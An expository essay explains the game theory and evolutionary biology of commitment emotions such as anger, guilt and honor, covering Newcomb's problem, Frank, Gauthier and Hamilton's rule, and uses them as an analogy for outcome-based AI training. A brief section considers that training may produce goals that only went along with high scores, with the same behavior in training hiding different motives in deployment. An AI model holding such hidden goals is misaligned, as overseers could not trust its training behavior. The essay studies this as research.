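# Natural selection of commitment emotions as an analogy for outcome-based training

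## What a commitment problem is, and why selection might solve it

A commitment problem arises when a person would gain if others expected her to act in a certain way later, but the act itself will bring her nothing when the time comes. Many threats and promises have this form. Since 1960, economists, psychologists and philosophers have developed a theory that anger, guilt and a sense of honor solve such problems, and that natural selection spread these emotions for that reason. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also shape their systems by results, rewarding behavior that scores well so that it becomes more frequent. Some researchers look to evolution for hints about what tendencies this training will produce. How well evolution can guide them depends on whether and how it solved commitment problems in people, and on how closely training resembles natural selection.

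### The herder and the thief

Suppose a herder who lives far from any police owns ten goats, and a neighbor is thinking of stealing three of them. After a theft, the herder could go after the thief, but the thief would already have eaten or sold the goats, and a fight would leave the herder with injuries as bad for him as losing two more. He would end up with the equivalent of five goats if he fought and seven if he did nothing. A herder who weighs gains against losses will therefore do nothing, and the neighbor, who can predict this, steals the goats.

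Now suppose the herder has a temper. He will go after a thief however much the fight would hurt him, and the neighbor knows it. A fight would do the neighbor five goats' worth of harm, more than the three goats he would gain, so he doesn't steal, and the herder keeps all ten goats without having to fight.

The numbers are invented, but people do live in such conditions. In *How the Mind Works*, the psychologist Pinker (1997) writes that in many societies a thirst for vengeance is a person's only protection against deadly raids, and he names remote herders and street gangs among the groups that treat it as a virtue. *Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It* (2017), an article on revenge and deterrence, examines nuclear strategy, which has the same structure. A retaliatory strike cannot undo the damage of the first attack, so a country gains nothing by retaliating once it has been attacked. The enemy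 is deterred because it expects the country to retaliate anyway.

From here on, *commitment* means being disposed in advance to act in a way that will bring no net material benefit when the time comes. A *disposition* is a standing tendency to act a certain way in a type of situation, whether it comes from a feeling, a habit, a rule in a computer program or anything else. Material benefits include goats, safety and offspring. They exclude feelings, because an avenger may greatly enjoy his revenge. According to *Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It*, people take revenge for the pleasure they expect from striking back, not to deter anyone later. Fessler and Quintelier, in *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*, use the term "subjective commitment" for cases where a person values the act in itself, as distinct from acting because he thinks it an effective means to an end.

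A person can also escape a commitment problem by changing their own incentives. Pinker imagines a buyer who values a car at $20,000 and makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000 for it. At any higher price, he would lose more on the bet than he could gain on the car. The dealer still makes a profit at $16,000, so has to accept. If the buyer had instead merely announced his limit in public, and everyone knew he could not stand the shame of going back on his word, he would get the car at the same price. The shame would deter him from paying more, as the bet did, but without changing the money at stake, so it is a commitment in the sense just defined.

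### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of the trouble with promises is the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Two players meet once. Each chooses to cooperate or to defect without knowing what the other will do, and nothing outside the game enforces an agreement. These are the payoffs to one player:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 0.9 | 0 |
| **You defect** | 1 | 0.6 |

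A game is a prisoner's dilemma if its payoffs are in the same order as these: a lone defector gets the most, followed by players who both cooperate, then players who both defect, and a lone cooperator gets the least. In this example, defecting gives you 0.1 more than cooperating if the other player cooperates and 0.6 more if he defects, so you do better by defecting in either case, and so does he. If you both reason this way, you get 0.6 each, when you could have had 0.9 each by cooperating.

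Promising to cooperate does not help by itself. If the other player believes the promise and cooperates, breaking it earns 1 and keeping it earns 0.9. Two people who were disposed to keep such promises, and could recognize that disposition in each other, would each give up the extra 0.1 but earn 0.3 more than each of two people who were free to break their promises and both defected.

### Newcomb's problem and two rules for choosing

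Philosophers disagree about whether a sufficiently rational player would find a way to cooperate, and the dispute is between two rules. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best causal effects. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that, taken as evidence, indicates the best expected result. The two rules agree in most everyday choices, because an act that helps to cause a result is usually good evidence of it.

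They diverge in a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives this version. You face a transparent box with £1,000 in it and a blue box whose contents you cannot see. You may take only the blue box or both boxes. Last night a demon scanned your brain to predict your choice. She put £1,000,000 in the blue box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that you would take both. Her past predictions have almost always been right.

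Under CDT, you take both boxes. The demon has already filled the blue box or left it empty, and your choice cannot change that. Whether the blue box holds £1,000,000 or nothing, taking both boxes gets you £1,000 more than taking the blue box alone.

Under EDT, you should take only the blue box. Suppose you are 95% confident in the demon's prediction. If you take only the blue box, your expected payoff is 0.95 × £1,000,000 = £950,000. If you take both boxes, it is 0.05 × £1,001,000 + 0.95 × £1,000 = £51,000.

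Philosophers have disagreed about this for more than fifty years. Defenders of one box point out that nearly everyone who took one box left with £1 million, while most of those who took both left with £1,000. Defenders of two boxes reply that people who fly business class are generally richer than people who fly economy, but buying a business-class ticket will not make you rich. Likewise, they hold, the demon offered the one-boxers better options before they chose, and their choice then cost them £1,000. They add that a friend who had looked inside the blue box would advise you to take both, whatever she had seen.

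The prisoner's dilemma becomes a Newcomb problem when the players resemble each other. Suppose you are 80% confident that the other player will choose as you do. With the payoffs in the table, your expected payoff is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 given that you cooperate, and 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68 given that you defect. EDT therefore favors cooperation, but it would favor defection if your confidence were below about 77%. CDT favors defection however confident you are, because your choice doesn't affect the other player's.

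If the herder has no later thief to deter, he would not take revenge under either EDT or CDT. He decides after the theft, when he already knows that the goats are gone, so taking revenge would no longer be evidence that the neighbor had left them alone. This is true even though EDT can seem to favor being the kind of person whom others treat well. His temper is a commitment in the full sense, since someone who weighs each act separately would reject revenge under either theory.

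### Choosing an act and being selected for a disposition

Something other than choice may explain the herder's temper. A *selector* is any process that keeps or strengthens dispositions according to their results. Natural selection is a selector that acts on *fitness*, the expected number of offspring. Selectors need not be biological. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) includes cultural change among the processes that the theory's mathematics describes. The mathematics requires only that behaviors become more common when they do better than average, and nobody in the population has to reason about them.

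Suppose that goats stand in for offspring and that thieves can tell a hot-tempered herder from a calculating one. Hot-tempered herders keep ten goats and calculating herders keep seven. Over generations, hot-tempered herders will make up a growing share of the population, even though the calculating herder would have made the better decision whenever a theft did occur.

The two verdicts differ because they are based on different outcomes. The calculator compares what he can still get after the theft, when a temper has already either brought its benefit or failed to. Selection depends on how a whole life went, including all the nights when no thief came. The business-class reply doesn't change the result of selection. Whether one-boxers earned their million or merely had better options is a fair question about the rationality of a choice, but a process that kept people according to the money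 they went home with would keep the one-boxers.

The people whom selection favors do not need to know any of this either. On Pinker's account, people feel anger and gratitude because these feelings helped their ancestors, not because they hope to gain by them. The emotion can be entirely sincere, and any calculation behind it, if there is one, is not in the person's mind.

All this depends on whether thieves can recognize a hot temper. If a share *v* of them recognize a hot-tempered herder and keep away, while the rest rob him and get a fight, he averages 10*v* + 5(1 − *v*) goats. That is more than the calculator's seven only when *v* is above 0.4. If nobody can recognize a hot temper, he averages five goats and selection removes the trait.

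The prisoner's dilemma shows the same limit. Suppose that a share *p* of a large population always cooperates, the rest always defect, and people meet at random. Cooperators average 0.9*p* and defectors average 0.6 + 0.4*p*, which is higher whatever *p* is. Defectors take over, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives for prisoner's dilemmas in general, and everyone ends up with 0.6. Lacking foresight is therefore not enough for a selector to solve commitment problems. When strangers meet at random and their dispositions are hidden, selection leads to defection, as CDT does. The outcome can change if people recognize one another's dispositions, as in the economist Robert Frank's theory. Frank modeled tastes that bind people to acts they will later find unattractive, and in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987) he asks whether a selfish person would want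 a conscience. The outcome can also change if cooperators mostly meet other cooperators. In *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision*, Skyrms found the right framework for this case in a classic statement of EDT.

### The argument from analogy

Training can be a selector too. A system's *policy* is the rule, often probabilistic, by which it chooses its actions. *Reward* is the score the training process gives its behavior. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* describes a basic cycle in which the system attempts a task, and the training process scores the attempt and then adjusts the system to score higher. *Outcome-based training* changes a system according to the reward its behavior obtained, without judging its reasons. A system that kept a promise out of something like honor would get the same reward as one that kept it out of calculation.

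The analogy with evolution can then be set out as an argument:

1. Natural selection kept or removed dispositions according to their results, without foresight and without regard to anyone's reasons.
2. In humans it produced commitment emotions in this way: anger, guilt and a sense of honor spread because it paid to have them and for others to know it.
3. Outcome-based training also keeps or removes dispositions according to their results, without regard to reasons.
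4. The conditions that made commitment pay in human evolution are present in training as well.
5. Therefore outcome-based training may give AI systems dispositions similar to the commitment emotions.

Premise 1 is ordinary evolutionary theory. Premise 2 is a disputed historical claim about why people have the emotions they have. The review article *Emotions as strategic signals* examines how much of Frank's theory would still hold if the game theory it rests on were rejected. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, admires the theory but doubts that emotions are as hard to fake as it requires, since many psychopaths seem trustworthy. If a reputation built up over repeated dealings keeps most people honest, emotions may have mattered less as signals than premise 2 implies.

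Premise 3 describes only part of how developers make current systems. Before any reward-based training, these systems learn from a vast amount of human writing. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* counts this as one of many differences between AI training and natural selection, and argues that a system that has human concepts such as honesty from an early stage is more likely to end up with motives built around them. This complicates the analogy, because an AI system that behaved vengefully might have picked the behavior up from human texts. It would then resemble people without having gone through anything like their evolution.

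The analogy depends mostly on premise 4, which people who draw the comparison casually tend to leave unstated. The herder's temper benefited him because his neighbor could predict him. A system that trains alone on mathematics problems has nobody to deter or reassure. Even where other parties do predict the learner, it is unclear whether training would credit the resulting reward to the whole policy or only to the action just taken. Researchers have since studied this question with numerical versions of Newcomb's problem.

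The step to the conclusion is also open to doubt, because "similar dispositions" could mean similar behavior or similar motives. AI 2027 lists several goals that training might produce, including a desire to score highly and goals that merely went along with high scores during training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post about the idea that AI systems end up with whatever motives lead to their own selection, warns that nearly identical behavior in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motive behind it. The post also concedes that the model leaves out what happens when a system reflects on its own motives. A system that can do so might keep a disposition it got from training or reason its way out of it.

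## 1960 to 1988: emotions that make threats and promises believable

### From blackmail to guilt

The modern theory begins with *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), a book on bargaining and deterrence by the economist Thomas Schelling. In one of its cases, a kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to release his victim, but is afraid she will go to the police. She gladly promises not to, but both know she will have no reason to keep her word once she is free, so he reluctantly concludes that he has to kill her. Schelling suggests that she confess to something he could use to blackmail her or, if she has nothing to confess, do something shameful in front of him. Frank (1988), in *Passions within Reason*, retells the story and adds that she would still dislike keeping quiet afterwards, but less than she would dislike being unable to make a believable promise.

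The blackmail material works like the bet in Pinker's car example, because it changes what the victim stands to lose. The later theory is about whether a feeling can have the same effect without any blackmail material.

The biologist Robert Trivers came to a different explanation of the emotions in his 1971 paper on reciprocal altruism, which, Pinker recounts, developed George Williams's suggestion about how animals could evolve to help non-relatives. Helping benefits an animal if the other returns the favor later, and if helpers stop helping those who don't. Trivers argued that in humans, selection had shaped emotions to regulate this exchange. Moralistic anger stops a person from continuing to give to a cheat, and it frightens the cheat into dealing fairly. Guilt drives a cheat to make amends before the partner breaks off relations. An article in Prospect describes these emotions as mediators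 between an inner calculator and outward behavior, and treats the idea as much the same as Frank's.

The two ideas differ in whether the parties expect to meet again. Trivers's partners do, so anger and guilt benefit them later in the same relationship, and someone who patiently calculated their own interest would often act the same way. Frank wanted to explain honesty and revenge where no later dealings can make up for the loss. In his opening example, a man named Jones owns a $200 briefcase. Taking a thief to court would cost him $300 in lost earnings, and he is about to move to a distant city, so he has no reputation to protect. Like the herder, he keeps his property only if the thief knows he has a temper.

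Frank acknowledges that several economists saw this before him. Schelling sketched it in a short paper in 1978, George Akerlof stated it more fully in 1983, and Jack Hirshleifer went further in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*, a 1984 working paper published in 1987. Hirshleifer distinguished affections, such as steady goodwill toward someone regardless of what they do, from passions, such as anger and gratitude, which respond to what someone has just done. Frank says, though, that none of these writers examined how other people come to notice such a disposition, which brings no benefit unless they do.

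### Two games, worked backward

*The Evolution of Morality and the Role of Commitment* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) uses two small games to show what a known disposition can achieve. In both games, one player moves first and the other responds. The games can be solved by *backward induction*, which means working out what the second player will do in each situation she might face, and then what the first player, who foresees this, will choose.

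In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer suggests how to divide 4 euros, in whole euros. Both players get the proposed amounts if the responder accepts, and nothing if she rejects. A responder who cares only about money accepts 1 euro, because she would otherwise get nothing. If she is offered 0, she gets nothing either way. The proposer therefore offers 0 if she would accept it and 1 if she wouldn't, so he keeps at least 3 euros.

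Now let the proposer know that this responder rejects anything below 2. His earnings change as follows:

| Offer to the responder | Proposer earns if she takes any positive amount | Proposer earns if she rejects less than 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 or 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

Offering 2 now serves his own interest best. The responder at least doubles her money and never has to reject an offer.

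Anger can give her this disposition. If accepting 1 euro while the proposer keeps 3 would make her so resentful that she would pay more than 1 euro to avoid the feeling, she really does prefer to leave with nothing. Frank compares such an emotion to a tax on certain behavior. It discourages the act, but a large enough temptation can still overcome it.

In the *trust game*, a trustor has 3 euros and can keep them or send them to a trustee. If he sends them, they become 6, and the trustee decides whether to return 0, 2, 4 or all 6. A trustee who cares only about money returns nothing. The trustor foresees this and keeps his 3 euros, so the trustee gets nothing.

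If the trustor knows she will return 4, he sends the money. He finishes with 4 instead of 3, and she finishes with 2 instead of nothing. Returning 2 would not be enough, because he would do better by keeping his 3.

Here guilt makes her return 4 euros, and it has to be fairly strong. Once she has the 6 euros, returning 4 leaves her with 2. Her guilt at keeping everything must therefore outweigh a gain of 4 euros, and her guilt at returning only 2 must outweigh a gain of 2 euros.

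Guilt in the trust game makes both players richer, while anger in the ultimatum game only moves money from the proposer to the responder. If the proposer is just as stubborn about offering no more than 1, both get nothing. The difference grows when people can choose their partners. A trustor with two candidates will pick the one who feels guilt, but Akdeniz and van Veelen point out that a proposer would rather deal with someone who rejects less.

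No single fixed weight on the other person's money would make someone reject an offer of 1 euro in the ultimatum game and return 4 euros in the trust game. Anger at an insulting offer and guilt at a betrayal can produce both choices, because each emotion depends on what has happened. Steady ill will would be enough in the ultimatum game. A responder who minds each euro the proposer gets as much as losing 50 cents of her own would value an offer of 1 at 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and reject it, and would value an offer of 2 at 2 − 1 = 1 and accept it. But in the trust game she would return nothing, so nobody would trust her. With steady goodwill, she would accept any positive offer in the ultimatum game. In the trust game, she would keep all 6 euros if she valued each euro the trustor gets at 50 cents, and return all 6 if she valued it at more than a full euro. Akdeniz and van Veelen make a related argument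 against theories that explain ultimatum rejections by dispositions that evolved for helping relatives. Those theories predict the same degree of goodwill or ill will toward a given person, whichever of the two is ahead.

Anger loses its advantage in the ultimatum game when the proposer cannot tell angry responders from calculating ones. Offering 1 earns him 3 if the responder accepts and nothing if she rejects, so once more than a third of responders would reject, he does better by offering 2 and keeping 2 for certain. But then he offers 2 to everybody, so calculating responders do as well as angry ones, and selection neither favors anger nor removes it as long as nobody makes a low offer. Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, stresses that evolutionary processes can easily settle on outcomes in this game that backward induction rules out, so fair offers in a laboratory do not show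 that people can read each other's tempers. Akdeniz and van Veelen reply to one family of such models, in which a steady supply of mutants or mistakes keeps some responders rejecting low offers. They argue that under strong selection these models need unreasonably high mutation rates to raise offers to the levels seen in experiments.

### Frank's model of honest people and cheats

A disposition can help its owner only if other people find out about it in time. Someone who blushes when lying suffers for it in the moment, but Frank argued in his 1987 paper that being known as a blusher is a great advantage where people need to trust each other. His book adds other signs of a person's disposition, including posture, breathing, tone of voice, sweating and the movements of the face and eyes. In his story of a political rally in Berkeley, an Irish setter came out of the crowd, walked around a young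 man who sat drugged and blank-faced on some steps, and urinated on his back. Even a dog of a breed that is not especially clever had picked out the one person there who would do nothing about it.

Such signs don't have to be reliable every time. Frank compares them to a forecast of a 20% chance of rain, which can be very useful to someone planning a day outdoors. He also asks readers to imagine losing $1,000 in an envelope with their name on it, and to think of an unrelated person who would certainly return it. Most people can name someone. They can't have learned this by watching that person in the same situation, because they would never have known if the person had kept the money. They believe the person would feel terrible about keeping it. Frank admits this only shows that people believe they can judge character, and they may be wrong.

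The theory must also explain why dishonest people are still around. In an example joint venture, two cooperators earn 4 each and two defectors earn 2 each, but when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 6 and the cooperator earns nothing. A cooperator can pay 1 to inspect possible partners and be sure of dealing with another cooperator, which nets her 3. If she accepts a partner at random instead, she earns on average 4 times the share of cooperators in the population. The two choices are equally good when that share is three quarters.

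When cooperators make up less than three quarters of the population, they pay the fee and deal only with one another. They earn 3 each, while defectors are left with each other and earn 2, so the share of cooperators grows. Above three quarters, inspection isn't worth the fee, so cooperators stop checking and defectors can exploit them. With 80% cooperators, for example, a cooperator averages 3.2 and a defector averages 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2, so the share of defectors grows. The population therefore moves back toward three quarters cooperators, and neither type takes over.

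In *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, Frank writes that a society will have more defectors the more people must pay to judge character. He writes that if every defector were born with a letter D on the forehead, defectors would have to deal with their own kind and would die out. In the example, a fee of *c* for inspecting a partner gives a stable share of 1 − *c*/4 cooperators, so lowering the fee from 1 to 0.4 raises their share from 75% to 90%. If the fee is above 2, cooperators who inspect their partners earn less than defectors earn from each other, and cooperation disappears.

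### Mimics

So far we have assumed that paying the fee gives certainty about whether someone is trustworthy. But people who benefit from looking trustworthy can benefit even more if they also cheat. Frank cites Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, who wrote to his sister after meeting Hitler in September 1938 that Hitler seemed like a man who would keep his word, despite the ruthlessness in his face.

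Suppose instead that mimicry sometimes works, so each defector has a 10% chance of passing inspection, and those who pass pair off at random. When half the population are cooperators, they make up 50 of every 55 people who pass. After the fee, a cooperator averages about 2.6 and a defector about 2.4, so the cooperators' share still grows. When only a fifth are cooperators, they average about 1.9 against the defectors' 2.3, and their share shrinks. Cooperators can now spread only once they exceed a third of the population, and their share then levels off at about 71%. If defectors pass more than about 18% of the time, cooperators do worse than defectors whatever their share of the population, and eventually vanish.

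This weakens a common explanation of why honesty survives. Collins describes a balance in which, when honest people become rare, they go to great trouble to find each other and prosper from trading together. That works when inspection is accurate, but when some cheats get through, a small honest minority can be worse off than the cheats. Cheats then far outnumber honest people, so even a low error rate lets in many cheats for each honest partner found. The model can therefore explain how a mixed population lasts, but not how honest people first became common.

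Frank uses butterflies to explain why mimicry doesn't make emotional signs useless. Birds learn to avoid the monarch, which tastes foul, and the viceroy benefits from similar wing markings without having to produce the taste. If perfect mimics could evolve instantly and without using any resources, they would outnumber monarchs, and birds would have no reason to avoid the markings. Frank concludes that where genuine and fake carriers of a sign have coexisted for a long time, copying it must be slow or use a lot of resources. (Biologists found in 1991 that birds dislike the taste of viceroys too, but the logic doesn't depend on this example.) Likewise, he argues, people would long ago have stopped relying on emotional signs that carried no information.

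Frank also suggests that emotional signs of honesty are hard to fake because character needs practice. In his account, someone who cheats whenever it is safe will gradually lose the feelings that would have made him look honest. Frank applies this to tipping in a restaurant in a distant city. The waiter can't retaliate, but leaving without tipping weakens a disposition that other people will notice elsewhere. Frank came to see paying his income tax in the same way, as an investment in staying honest, though he was not certain that it returned more than he could safely have kept by cheating.

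This ingenious reply to the would-be mimic changes the theory. If an honest act today maintains a character that attracts partners next year, then the act benefits the person who does it, and someone farsighted who acted only on calculated self-interest might tip as well. His explanation of why evolution would use emotions at all has a similar problem. As Collins reports it, people give too much weight to immediate gains, and guilt counteracts this by making cheating unpleasant at once. On that account, guilt keeps impatient people from damaging a reputation that was worth protecting anyway, which is closer to Trivers's theory than to the briefcase example. An act shows commitment in the full sense only when the person loses more by it than they will later gain from it.

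Akdeniz and van Veelen concede that once a committed type is established, a mutant that only seems committed has an advantage whenever signs of commitment are noisy or people vary. They propose to set this problem aside and look at behavior. They argue that because people reject unfair offers and return money entrusted to them, evolution must have found some way for people to commit themselves, and that the interesting question is how. This is a reasonable research strategy, but it doesn't answer Binmore, who explains the same behavior by habits that people carry over from repeated dealings. In his view, laboratory subjects begin by following social norms that work in everyday life, where others can punish cheats, and drop those norms as they learn. He notes that somewhat more than half of subjects cooperate the first time they play a prisoner's dilemma, while about 90% end up contributing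 nothing in experiments on paying for public goods. Behavior in ultimatum games changes much less over ten or so rounds, which Binmore attributes to the game's many stable outcomes.

### Gauthier's constrained maximizers

Frank's model concerns which people prosper. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier made a stronger claim, that it is rational both to be the kind of person who keeps agreements and to keep them when the time comes. He contrasted two dispositions. A *straightforward maximizer* always chooses the act that serves him best given what others do. A *constrained maximizer* cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, provided this leaves her better off than if everyone defected, and defects against everyone else.

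Gauthier assumed that people are *translucent*, meaning that others can judge their disposition imperfectly but better than by guessing. Whether constrained maximizers do better then depends on how often they are fooled. In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, the payoffs were 0.9 for mutual cooperation, 0.6 for mutual defection, 1 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. Suppose half the population are constrained maximizers, who recognize each other 80% of the time and otherwise defect. If a straightforward maximizer fools one of them in 20% of their meetings, constrained maximizers average 0.66 and straightforward maximizers 0.64. If he fools them in 30%, the averages are 0.63 and 0.66, so straightforward maximizers do better.

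Critics mostly attacked the next step, the inference that if a disposition is worth having, acting on it is rational. By the time a player acts, the other player has already formed an opinion of him, so defecting still brings 1 instead of 0.9. A person may therefore have good reason to acquire a disposition that makes her act irrationally. The herder could likewise be glad of his temper even if fighting was irrational by a calculation of payoffs.

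Binmore objected to the mathematics of constrained maximization. In game theory, the payoffs are supposed to include everything that matters to a player, so she defects if defecting gives her more whatever the other player does. If she cooperates because she would otherwise feel guilty, the payoffs left out her guilt and the game was never a prisoner's dilemma. If she bound herself beforehand, the model must include that earlier move and whatever prevents her from undoing it. A constrained maximizer seems to fit neither case, because she has the preferences of a player in a prisoner's dilemma but doesn't act on them.

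Don Ross and Paul Dumouchel applied this criticism to Frank in *Emotions as strategic signals* (2004). They read Frank as committed to a version of constrained maximization, especially after later revisions to his theory, and they accept Binmore's conclusion that no consistent mathematics can describe games that allow it. But they thought Frank had noticed something real. They proposed that emotions are social signals that belong to culturally evolved conventions, rather than inner states that show involuntarily on the face, and that they help people settle which of several possible games they are playing. On this view, emotions can act as commitment devices in an *assurance game*, where each player prefers to cooperate if the other does, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

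Frank replied in the same journal, defending the idea that people can detect sincerity, and Ross and Dumouchel (2004) responded with *Sincerity is Just Consistency*. The best reply to the charge about constrained maximization is to distinguish a player's payoffs in her own preferences from her payoffs in money or offspring. Suppose defecting against a cooperator gives her guilt worth 0.3. Counting the guilt, she gets 0.7 from betraying a cooperator and 0.9 from cooperating with him, so she cooperates if he does. Against a defector, she still gets 0.6 from defecting and 0 from cooperating, so she defects. That is an assurance game, as Ross and Dumouchel say, and she plays it by ordinary maximization. But betrayal would still have brought her 1 in money or offspring, which is what selection works on, so by that measure she is in a prisoner's dilemma. This account doesn't require her to act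 against her own preferences, and the title of Frank's 1987 paper, which is a question about what utility function a selfish person would choose, already puts the matter in terms of preferences.

However, Frank made this confusion easy by treating "rational" and "self-interested" as synonyms in his book and remarking that nothing important depends on the choice between them. A reviewer in the New York Review of Books complained in 1989 that he switches between saying that people care less about material benefit than economists think and saying that they obtain it by a less direct route. The first claim is about motives and the second is about selection. Both can be true, but the theory depends on keeping them separate.

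Separating the payoffs does not solve the problem of mimics. A player who feels guilt has no wish to betray a cooperator, but a player without guilt does, and both can make the same conventional signals. Ross and Dumouchel's version, like Frank's, therefore needs some way to tell the two players apart. Binmore calls the assumption that people can do this the Transparent Disposition Fallacy, and accuses both Frank and Gauthier of it. He notes that Darwin considered the idea at length in his book on emotional expression and rejected it, and that any newspaper is full of successful deceit.

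The label is unfair to Frank's model. Frank never assumed that dispositions were transparent, and he expected some cheats to succeed, so stories of deceit are consistent with his theory. Binmore's doubt is more damaging when applied to how often cheats succeed. In the example with mimics, the population stayed mostly honest when cheats passed one inspection in ten, but no honest people were left when cheats passed one in five. In 1993 Frank and his colleagues published a study of how well people detect cheats.

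## 1964 to 2002: cooperation among agents that meet their own kind

Frank's honest people prosper only if they can recognize each other. Cooperation can also spread without recognition if cooperators meet each other more often than they would by chance. Relatives, for example, tend to live near each other and share genes, so an animal with a gene for helping its neighbors is more likely than most to have neighbors with the same gene. Such an animal is committed in the sense used here, but nobody has to know its disposition beforehand.

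### Hamilton's rule

The biologist William Hamilton worked out the condition for this in 1964. Suppose a gene makes its carrier help another individual. The helper has *c* fewer offspring as a result, and the recipient has *b* more. Under Hamilton's rule, the gene spreads if

*rb* > *c*

where *r* is the relatedness of the two. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins, so a gene for giving up one offspring spreads if a sibling gains more than two by it, or a cousin more than eight.

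The philosopher Brian Skyrms derived the rule from the chances of meeting each type in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"* (2002). Call helpers cooperators and the rest defectors. Let *p*(C|C) be the chance that a cooperator's partner is a cooperator, and *p*(C|D) the chance that a defector's partner is one. A cooperator pays *c* and receives *b* with probability *p*(C|C). A defector pays nothing and receives *b* with probability *p*(C|D). Cooperators therefore do better if

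[*p*(C|C) − *p*(C|D)] × *b* > *c*

This is Hamilton's rule, where *r* is the difference in brackets, or how much more likely a cooperator is than a defector to meet a cooperator. When meetings are random, *r* is zero, and help that lowers the helper's own fitness cannot spread. Meeting relatives is only one way to raise *r*. Skyrms quotes Hamilton writing in 1975 that it makes no difference whether altruists end up together because they are related, because they recognize each other, or because the gene for altruism also affects where its carriers like to live.

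The derivation assumes that a helper gives up the same amount, and its partner gains the same amount, whatever the partner does. Okasha and Martens note in *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour* that Hamilton's original work made this assumption. The assumption fails in many games, including the prisoner's dilemma used here.

In 1971 Hamilton proposed a shortcut for analyzing games, which is to add *r* times the partner's payoff to each player's own payoff and see which choice scores higher. The shortcut gives the right answer in his own example, but Skyrms found a case where it gives the wrong one. In that case, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 2 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 7 and the cooperator gets 1. The players are clones, so *r* is 1. By the shortcut, cooperating with a cooperator scores 3 + 3 = 6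 and defecting against one scores 7 + 1 = 8, so defectors should be able to invade a population of cooperators. But clones meet only their own type, so cooperators always get 3, defectors always get 2, and the invasion fails.

The mistake changes what kind of motive one would expect selection to produce. An animal that cared about its partner's payoff as much as its own would defect against a cooperator in this game. Selection among clones instead favors an animal that chooses whichever action gives the highest payoff when its partner chooses it too. Economists later explored this difference with a type of preference they named *Homo moralis*.

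### Two formulas for fitness

In his 1994 paper, Skyrms had already put the effect of non-random meetings in a general form, and he noticed that it reproduced a dispute about rational choice. Imagine a large population whose members pair up, play a game and have offspring in proportion to their payoffs. Write *V*(*A*, *B*) for the payoff to an individual of type *A* that meets one of type *B*, and *p*(*B*) for the share of type *B* in the population. If individuals pair at random, the expected fitness of type *A* is

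*F*(*A*) = Σ *p*(*B*) × *V*(*A*, *B*)

where the sum runs over all the types it could meet. Expected utility has the same form in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), by the statistician Leonard Savage. In Savage's theory, a person weighs each outcome of an act by the probability of the state of the world that would produce it, and those probabilities are the same whichever act she is considering. Here, the partner's type takes the place of the state of the world.

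When pairing is not random, cooperators and defectors face different mixtures of partners, and the weights have to reflect this:

*F*(*A*) = Σ *p*(*B*|*A*) × *V*(*A*, *B*)

Here *p*(*B*|*A*) is the share of type *A*'s partners that belong to type *B*. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey used the same formula for the value of an act in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), with acts in place of types. He weighed each outcome by its probability given the act, as EDT does. The calculation that favored taking only the blue box in Newcomb's problem also used this formula.

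Fitness then determines how the population changes. In the replicator dynamics, the share of type *A* in the next generation is

*p*′(*A*) = *p*(*A*) × *F*(*A*) / *F̄*

where *F̄* is the average fitness of the whole population. With Savage's formula for *F*, defectors always beat cooperators in a prisoner's dilemma, as the first section showed. With Jeffrey's, the result depends on who meets whom.

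### Clones, second chances and neighbors

The payoffs in the first section were 0.9 for mutual cooperation, 0.6 for mutual defection, 1 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. If everyone meets only their own type, cooperators get 0.9 and defectors 0.6, so the ratio of cooperators to defectors grows by half in every generation. Cooperators who start at 1% of the population are a majority after 12 generations and about 97% after 20. Yet cooperation is a *strictly dominated* strategy, meaning another strategy would do better against every partner. Skyrms drew attention to this result because selection never establishes such a strategy when pairing is random.

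His example of detection gives cooperators a much weaker advantage. Individuals first pair at random. If two cooperators meet, they recognize each other and play. Everyone else returns to a pool, pairs at random again and plays. Let *p* be the cooperators' share of the population at the start. The pool contains the cooperators who did not meet another cooperator in the first round, a share *p*(1 − *p*) of the population, and all the defectors, a share 1 − *p*. Cooperators therefore make up *p*/(1 + *p*) of the pool, which is a defector's chance of playing a cooperator. A cooperator has two chances to meet another cooperator, and her overall chance of playing one is exactly double the defector's, 2*p*/(1 + *p*).

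If half the population cooperates, a cooperator has a 2/3 chance of meeting another and an average payoff of 0.6, while a defector has a 1/3 chance of meeting a cooperator and averages 0.73. At 90% cooperators, cooperators average about 0.85 and defectors about 0.79. The two types do equally well at 75%. Cooperation takes over above that share and dies out below it.

Frank's joint venture also had a balance at 75%, but there the population returned to it from either side, because a rare cooperator could pay a fee and be certain of a good partner. In this example she gets a single free look at a stranger, who is nearly always a defector.

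Cooperators can also stay together by not moving. Skyrms placed individuals on a line, where each plays with the neighbor on either side, and found that four adjacent cooperators can spread among defectors. In a row of *n* cooperators, those inside the row have two cooperating neighbors and average 0.9 per game. The two at the ends each have one defecting neighbor and average 0.45. The row therefore averages 0.9(*n* − 1)/*n*, while nearly all the defectors on a long line meet only each other and get 0.6. Three cooperators also average 0.6, but four average 0.675, so four is the smallest number that does better than those defectors. If offspring settle next to their parents, keeping the row together, cooperators will become a larger share of the population.

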